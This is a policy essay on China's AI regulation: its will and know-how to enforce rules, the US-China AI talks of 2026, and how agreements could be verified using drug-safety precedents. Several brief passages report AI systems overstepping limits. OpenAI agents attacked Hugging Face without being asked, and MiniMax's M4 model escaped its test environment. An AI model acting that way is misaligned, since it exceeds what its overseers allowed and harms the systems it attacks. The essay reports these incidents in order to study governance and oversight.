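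China also blocks Nvidia chips for the sake of self-reliance, even though this slows its AI developers. The block isn't evidence of how much the leadership values safety, but it does show that the leadership will accept slower AI progress in return for something it wants more.

### Zhang's case for deliberate leniency

Zhang thinks Western observers pay too much attention to what Chinese AI rules forbid and too little to the message they send. She borrows from the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that laws change behaviour partly by telling people what to expect and by giving them a point around which to coordinate, quite apart from any punishment. This matters more in China, in her view, for three reasons:

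- Policy often outweighs the text, so companies and officials read a new law for signs of what the leadership wants.
- Ministries send conflicting messages, and a law is more believable than a speech because rival ministries had to agree on it.
- New rules often open an enforcement campaign and tell the whole bureaucracy where to push.

Investors also learn from what officials cut from a draft. The first draft of China's e-commerce law had eight provisions on protecting data, and most were removed after companies lobbied. Investors took the cuts as encouragement. Zhang reads the 2023 generative AI rules the same way. Between the April draft and the July text, officials exempted services that the public can't use, replaced strict responsibility for accuracy with a duty to take suitable measures, and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content. To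 investors, these changes were a sign that officials who wanted growth had beaten those who wanted control.

The state has reasons for this leniency. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it would pay part of the cost of strict rules. In 2023 the economy was also weak, youth unemployment had passed 20%, and American chip controls had made AI a matter of national rivalry. Courts followed the state's lead. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright protection to an image made with AI, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use the technology.

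Leniency can end quickly, because officials answer to those above them and all have reason to show they have noticed a change in the leadership's mood. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators published draft rules on online lending. Ant Group's share sale was halted the next day, and draft competition rules for platforms followed about a week later. Regulators of banking, data and education then joined in. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises Zhang's pattern as a relaxed phase, a sudden strict phase and then another relaxed one.

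Zhang expects the government to act decisively once a risk is obvious, and the 2018 vaccine scandal fits her account closely. But AI risks may not become obvious until the harm is hard to reverse, so the strict phase could start too late.

The weakness of her theory is that it can explain almost any outcome, because it allows for both leniency and a turn to harsh rules. Testing it requires an account of when that turn comes, and Singer and Sheehan offer one. They track China's confidence in its technology and the health of its economy. Both were strong in 2020 and 2021, when the crackdown came, and both were weak in 2022 and 2023, when the rules softened. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, confidence has been high and the economy weak, a combination that had not occurred before in the period they study.

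### Sheehan's case for know-how

Zhang's argument is mostly about will, but Sheehan argues that capacity grows with each rule, which leaves behind tools and experience that make the next one easier to write and enforce. The best example is the algorithm register, which the CAC created for recommendation systems and reused for synthetic media and then generative AI, adjusting the questions along the way. The first meetings with companies about their submissions to the register were awkward, but officials learned from them what they didn't know.

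The labelling rules have developed in the same way. A 2022 regulation required a "conspicuous" label on synthetic content that might mislead people, but left the details open. The 2025 rules specified them in a compulsory standard, and officials have since begun to check files for the label. Regulators have clearly become more skilled over four years, though compliance on the platforms is still patchy.

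Experience doesn't make a badly written duty enforceable. Singer and Sheehan say that many provisions of the early rules were too vague to enforce, such as an order to "actively transmit positive energy". Sheehan also noted in 2023 that the CAC was skilled in regulating online content and that its leading role might weaken as regulation moved to other subjects. This narrow expertise has turned out to be the main limit, because officials don't learn about pathogens by blocking words.

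| Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Zhang: deliberate leniency | Sheehan: growing know-how |
|---|---|---|
| The top court makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they are at fault | Fits | Little bearing |
| Draft export rules make licences for new open weights almost automatic | Fits | Little bearing |
| The CAC sanctioned two ByteDance products over labels | Fits poorly | Fits well |
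| Companion rules led three large companies to withdraw products | Fits poorly, though officials did soften the draft | Fits well, since the rules reuse filing and app-store checks |
| No binding rule tests for hacking or weapons knowledge | Fits | Marks where the know-how stops |

Some of this evidence is mixed. Yablonskaya notes that, according to the official commentary on the court's opinion, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, and that the court sets a harsher standard for robots. A lenient rule for chatbots could therefore become a stricter one for agents without new legislation.

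The lenient phase seems to be ending for public services. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, driven by labelling and by rules for particular sectors. Enforcement has not resembled that of 2020, however, because no regulator has tried to make an example of a leading AI developer. One reason may be slower economic growth, which was 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to China Briefing, compared with 8.4% in 2021.

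Both arguments can be right. In that case, if the leadership turned strict tomorrow, officials could immediately tighten the rules on content, labels and filing, where they have practice. For dangerous capabilities, they would have to use blunt measures, such as stopping all releases.

### Where the errors come from

Analysts can misjudge China's capacity to enforce rules if they read only the rules themselves. An English-speaking analyst can find a translation of a new Chinese rule within days, but evidence on enforcement arrives months later, mostly in Chinese and often without company names. The text can also mislead if it is a draft. Sheehan's 2023 paper analysed the April draft and came out just as the government was finishing a much milder version, so it now carries a note about the change. An analyst who relied on the draft would have overestimated the burden on companies, but the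 final text alone doesn't show how much officials demand during filing.

Western analysts can misread Chinese AI policy documents because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. Companies write an "*anquan* self-assessment" for the algorithm register, and TC260's framework appears in English as both the AI Safety Governance Framework and the AI Security Governance Framework. Translating *anquan* as "safety" can make a document about hacking and forbidden speech look like a plan to prevent catastrophe, while "security" can make a real concern with loss of control look like more policing.

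In the best-known example, the law scholar Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, summed up the 2023 rules in a phrase that literally means that not developing is the greatest lack of *anquan*. Angela Zhang translates it as a statement about national security, but it could equally mean that falling behind is the least safe choice. Chinese officials can use the word without choosing between security and safety, and some of them may not see a difference.

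Western analysts can misjudge this capacity by relying on old scandals. In May 2023 Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley warned in *Foreign Affairs* that China was flirting with an AI catastrophe, and pointed to its record of mismanaged crises. Past failures are good evidence only if their causes remain. Someone who judged China's drug regulator by its huge backlog in 2014 would have been badly wrong by 2018, when it had more than ten times as many reviewers. Old scandals can still be informative, because although reviewing improved a great deal in those years, the habit of punishing quietly until the press finds out survived into the Shanghai gene-editing case.

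Foreign reports often repeat Chinese regulators' large numbers as results, although most of these numbers measure only how busy officials were. Official statements about policy direction also call for caution. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that policy now stresses "comprehensive regulation", but China Daily is a state newspaper describing state policy, and the enforcement record is a better guide to enforcement capacity.

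Thompson writes that very intelligent people in the AI industry have told him they are not China experts, then defended an American strategy that depends on what China will do. Some of them also benefit from that conclusion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race has distorted the debate on AI governance in both the US and China.

Chinese writers make a similar complaint about Americans. Experts quoted by Qi in the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, say that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China, which repeats the mistake of treating a foreign country as one actor. Other Chinese scholars object more usefully to the idea that gaps in the rules are signs of weakness. A group writing in *Science* defends the research exemption as a deliberate choice. They may be right, but the exemption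 leaves in-house models unchecked whether or not it was deliberate.

### Can outsiders measure will at all?

A more basic objection to all five readings is that foreigners can't know what the Chinese leadership wants. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that Chinese statements don't always match Chinese priorities, and that the state can redirect money very fast once it sees a strategic opportunity. Any forecast that depends on the leadership's present beliefs is therefore fragile.

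People who follow China closely run into this problem too. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, Sheehan said that his contacts disagreed about the Party's reaction. Some described officials who thought it was just another cyber problem, and others described officials who were shaken. He also suggested that Beijing worries less than Washington about terrorists using AI, because it fears foreign states more than foreign groups. Gewirtz told him he was wrong, since the Party under Xi plans constantly for the worst case.

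Public statements don't settle the question either. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that the article doesn't call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

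The objection is right about speeches but goes too far about everything else. Zhang's idea that some signals are harder to send than others gives a rough way to rank the evidence. An essay in *Qiushi* requires almost nothing of the leadership. A departmental measure requires several ministries to agree, and a law from the legislature requires many more. Acts that hurt favoured companies are the hardest to take. By that standard, the leadership's will to protect children from AI companions is well established, because three of the country's largest technology companies gave up a product. Its will to control open-weight models is still mostly talk, since the draft export rules would let nearly all of them through.

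Political will is hardest to judge where officials have never tried to enforce anything, because a state that doesn't want to test models for biological risks looks the same as one that can't. Outsiders can still judge capacity separately. For example, the CAC could not have a reliable test for loss of control by next month, however much it wanted one.

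## What does this mean for international agreements on AI?

In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks about the dangers of AI. By early December they had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these promises requires companies to do anything, so they do not yet show whether China can make its AI developers comply with an international agreement.

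### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks achieved little. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US president. Asia Society blames their failure on staffing by generalists who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. Singer's account suggests that the two sides' different aims also contributed.

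| Date in 2026 | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Beijing | China announced an AI dialogue as an outcome of the summit |
| 20 September | New York | Trade negotiators also discussed AI |
| 23–25 September | Washington | Both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed on a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account |
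| Mid-December | Miami | Next meeting of the two presidents, at the G20 summit |

Washington issued no statement of its own about the dialogue after the May summit. In September each government published one, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two statements match almost word for word, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The passages on AI don't define what counts as an incident.

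The two presidents described the talks differently. Trump posted on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but hours later Xi stood next to him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

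Trade officials represent both countries in the AI talks. In New York, Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American team with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). These officials have their presidents' trust, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked. But Asia Society points out that the US Treasury has little experience with AI and that Bessent's staff is small. Xinhua's account does not mention the CAC, which can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market.

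Putting AI into trade talks could also lead to a deal in which China promises safety measures and the United States sells it better chips. Singer thinks Washington should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. For now, Washington is moving away from one. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

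The evidence for the military promise is Bessent's statement to an American broadcaster that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), nine days after the meeting neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

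### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agreement that would reach companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

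1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this. Amodei compares it to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
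3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing would let companies keep training models while giving them time to make each one safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei suggested starting with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Countries would then set up systems to check each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system.

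In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as cooperation with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. China would have to slow down and accept checks without getting chips in return. That is a lot to ask of the country that is behind, since a slowdown on both sides would preserve the gap. Amodei wrote in his first essay that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, presumably to reassure Americans.

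Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The objection probably looks even stronger from Beijing. But the November essay also proposes American legislation that would bind Anthropic too, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. A country that is behind in AI would give up very little by accepting the ban on biological weapons.

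Embedded evaluators would be the hardest part to copy in China. The nearest Chinese precedent is the resident inspector in a vaccine factory. Beijing is very unlikely to let an American evaluator work inside DeepSeek, but it could send Chinese ones. Foreign governments would then need a reason to believe those evaluators' reports.

### Two ways to break a promise

A government can break a treaty on purpose, or it can try to keep it and fail to control its companies. If it cheats, the other side has to detect the violations and penalize them. If it can't enforce its own rules, it needs clearer duties, better tests and more trained staff, and sanctions would do little good. Providing this help is risky if the government is cheating. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that learning to test a model for an ability may also help a developer to build that ability.

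Scholars disagree about which kind of failure is more common. In 1993 Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually mean to keep their treaties, and that breaches mostly come from vague texts and limited capacity. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states appear to comply because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. The promises of 2026 fit the second view quite well, since governments give up almost nothing by setting up a channel for calling each other.

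An agreement on frontier AI would be unusually fragile because one company could break it. If each of China's nine leading developers had a 95% chance of keeping to a limit on training, independently of the others, the chance that all nine kept to it would be 0.95⁹, or about 63%. So even a sincere government with obedient companies would have more than a one-in-three chance of breaking the agreement.

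Medicines offer three cases where China made promises to foreigners or opened itself to their checks.

### Heparin, 2008

In December 2007 the US health department and China's drug regulator signed an agreement on the safety of drugs and medical devices. Within weeks American hospitals were reporting severe reactions to the contaminated heparin. The Changzhou plant that supplied the ingredient made it for export and had no Chinese drug licence, so the Chinese regulator did not inspect it. The US government was not checking the plant either, although both governments wanted safe medicines.

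Chinese officials then disputed that the contaminant had caused the deaths. Neither side could settle the question quickly, but both countries improved their checks. Laboratories adopted new tests that could detect the contaminant, and in November 2008 the FDA opened an office in Beijing, followed by others in Shanghai and Guangzhou.

The FDA's foreign offices had a mixed record. China held up visas for additional inspectors until Vice President Joe Biden raised the matter in Beijing in December 2013. From 2015 the FDA inspected more drug plants abroad than at home. But in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 46% of the posts in the foreign offices were vacant and that the FDA had not measured what the offices contributed to drug safety. During the pandemic, from March to September 2020, the FDA made three foreign inspections in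 total, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years.

The laboratory tests depended much less on Chinese cooperation, because anyone with a sample can run them. Similarly, anyone can test an open-weight model once it is public. Checking what happens before release requires the kind of access that the FDA struggled to keep.

### Fentanyl, 2019

Fentanyl is a very strong opioid, and by 2018 American officials regarded China as the main source of the illegal supply. China had banned 25 varieties one at a time, but chemists kept altering the molecule to get round the list. After Xi met Trump in Buenos Aires in December 2018, China promised to control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, and it did so on 1 May 2019.

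China kept this promise, and American officials reported a steep fall in direct shipments of finished fentanyl. Chinese sellers then switched to shipping precursors, ingredients that the new rule did not cover, to Mexico, where criminal groups made the drug. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022, then fell to about 48,000 in 2024. Many things affect these numbers, so they don't measure the rule's effect, but they do show that a government can keep its promise while the problem gets worse.

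The precursors are hard to police even for a willing government, because many have legal uses and China has a vast chemical industry. But the Chinese government was not always willing. It suspended cooperation on drugs in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed it only after Xi and Biden met in November 2023. China controlled three more precursors in September 2024, and in November 2025 it restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America. The United States was still asking for restrictions on precursors at the Washington summit, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

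An AI agreement could fail in both ways. If it limited training runs above a certain size, developers could turn to merging smaller models, much as the drug trade turned to precursors. China could also stop answering the incident channel because of a dispute over something else. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for cooperation on AI and warned Trump about Taiwan in the same meeting. A misunderstood cyberattack by an AI agent would be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, when China might also stop answering the channel.

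### The vaccine regulator

Chinese companies could not sell vaccines to UN agencies until China's vaccine regulator passed a World Health Organization assessment. Access to that market gave China a reason to let foreigners examine its laws, laboratories and staff. The first Chinese vaccine to qualify, in October 2013, was for Japanese encephalitis, and others followed.

This is the most encouraging of the three cases about China's capacity, although the passes did not prevent Changsheng's fraud. An AI version would assess a testing laboratory instead of individual models. In return, other countries could accept the laboratory's results, so that a Chinese developer would not have to repeat the tests abroad. A developer could still give false information to a laboratory that passed, so the arrangement would also need random retests.

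### Treaties without independent regulators

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" that could stop training runs, revoke licences and break up companies. No Chinese regulator has that independence, and the Party is unlikely to create one that does. China probably came closest with the State Electricity Regulatory Commission, which started work in 2003. The state planning agency kept control of electricity prices, and the government abolished the commission in 2013.

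If a treaty depended on such a regulator, it would probably fail gradually. Under pressure from ministries that want growth and a city government that wants to keep its star company, officials might let one developer under-report a training run, then accept a weakened test from another. Eventually a developer could be close to the treaty's limit, with the regulator either unaware or having agreed to ignore it, even if no leader in Beijing had decided to break the treaty.

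There are remedies for each weak point, though some are better than others.

**Competence is a better test of a regulator than independence.** China's nuclear safety regulator does well without independence, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects some Chinese plants. Those inspections are a limited precedent for AI, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil plants to offer. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would need to choose the sites.

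**An agreement should include tactful ways to monitor local officials.** Other countries can't easily write into a treaty that they distrust Chinese city governments. They can offer equipment, training and standard procedures, and the people who deliver them will see how local offices work. The WHO did something similar with vaccines. Beijing could add its own central inspection teams, as it did for pollution.

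**Recording what companies do with their chips.** Data centres could save copies of a model during training, and chips could log how companies used them. This would need the cooperation of Chinese chipmakers and data centre operators, so it is far from current practice. Party committees inside companies could also report evasion, but executives often run these committees and would be unlikely to report their own company unless their Party superiors demanded it.

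**The treaty has to stay worth more to China than breaking it.** The calculation for deterring a vaccine maker also applies to a government that weighs only gains and losses. Suppose that cheating would gain China 10 and that discovery would lose it chips and markets worth 40. Any chance of discovery above 25% is then enough to deter cheating. If China makes its own chips and the loss falls to 12, the chance has to be above 83%.

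Chips may already be losing their value as a reward. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China is building its own supply. He thinks Chinese chips are many years behind, and if so, export controls still hold China back. But if Chinese companies are buying few of the chips they are already allowed to buy, China is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in return for better ones.

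*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids some of these problems by relying less on trust. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation is used in training and tracks AI chips to check compliance. The two countries could cover most of the world's computing capacity. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. But foreigners can track Nvidia's chips far more easily than Huawei's, so the agreement would become harder to check with each year that China supplies its own chips.

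### Which promises China could keep

The commitments below run roughly from easy to hard. The third column describes China's position in December 2026.

| Commitment | What the government must be able to do | Can China do it now? | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious incidents | Hear about them and pass them on quickly | Yes, if officials know | A duty on companies to report |
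| Compare test methods | Send people who run the tests | Yes | Agreement on what stays secret |
| Enforce rules on public chatbots | Review, inspect and suspend services | Mostly | Nothing |
| Keep humans in military decisions | Control its own army | Yes, but outsiders can't check | Some form of evidence |
| Test frontier models before release | Get the model, test it and block it | Partly | A testing body with power over releases |
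| Limit the scale of training | Find large training runs and stop them | No | Chip and data centre records that others can check |
| Limit AI that improves itself in-house | See inside companies | No | Resident evaluators |

**Incident alerts.** Chinese officials can use the channel to report only the incidents they know about. MiniMax told the public that its M4 model had escaped its test environment, but if a company kept quiet, Beijing would have nothing to report. If China signed a promise to give warning, it would probably report an incident that was already public or was spreading to the United States (a 70–85% chance). The chance is perhaps 20–35% for an incident that only the Chinese government and one company knew about, judging from how long officials held back the first Changsheng penalty. In May, Sheehan had very low expectations of a hotline. The September agreement proved him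 wrong about whether one would be signed, but not about whether it would work.

Singer and Sheehan both recommend starting with shared tests. Staff at Shanghai AI Laboratory and at CAICT, the MIIT body that tests models, could take part for China. In July, CAICT launched an international initiative in Geneva to pool methods for evaluating models. Singer would exclude the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data and the specialist knowledge that could make a model more dangerous in fields such as biology. Asia Society's analysts expect talks on biological and nuclear risks to go better than talks on hacking, because neither country wants such weapons to spread, while each accuses the other of cyberattacks.

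**Public services.** China could already enforce an agreement on protecting children from chatbots about as well as most countries could. Foreigners would gain little unless the agreement also covered services that Chinese companies offer only abroad.

Outside help could make the most difference in testing models before release, because China has the power to block a release and mainly lacks the tests. A joint ban on models that help to make biological weapons would be a good first case, because both governments already say they fear that danger.

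A Chinese promise about how companies train AI or use it in-house would be close to worthless today, even if Xi meant it, because officials have no regular way to learn what happens inside a company. The United States also couldn't tell whether the Chinese state had ordered a secret project, which would call for retaliation, or had failed to notice it, which would call for help. Verification therefore has to come before the promise.

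Verification takes years to build, so the two governments could start by each keeping its own records. China could require data centres to log large training runs under its own law, without showing the logs to anyone. If a treaty came later, inspectors could examine those logs.

### The United States has gaps too

Chinese negotiators could fairly reply that Washington can't keep such promises either. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up voluntary 30-day early access to new models but expressly rules out compulsory licences. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, gives the national standards institute only a consulting role, and doesn't make clear how the scheme connects to the government's own model testers at CAISI.

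The worst publicly known incident of the summer also involved an American company. If China had asked in June for a guarantee that no American model would attack foreign computers, the United States could not have honoured it. Like China, the United States does have blunt powers. Asia Society reports that the administration used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. That stopped access to one model but set no standard for other companies to follow.

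American commitments also tend not to last. A president can drop an agreement that a predecessor made without Senate approval, and the Geneva channel lasted less than a year. Xi has been in power since 2012, so Chinese commitments depend less on elections, though China can suspend them suddenly, as it did in the fentanyl case.

Outsiders can find out what went wrong more easily in the United States than in China. METR, an independent American evaluator, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack the same summer, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House has asked the rest of the industry to take similar steps, but companies can refuse. In China, outsiders depend much more on what a company or the state chooses to disclose.

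The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands checks on China alone. But it doesn't make it easier for China to keep a promise to limit training, and it means the United States could fail in the same way. A limit on training would therefore need a new American law as well as new Chinese testing and reporting powers. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so for now the American law looks at least as far off as the Chinese powers.
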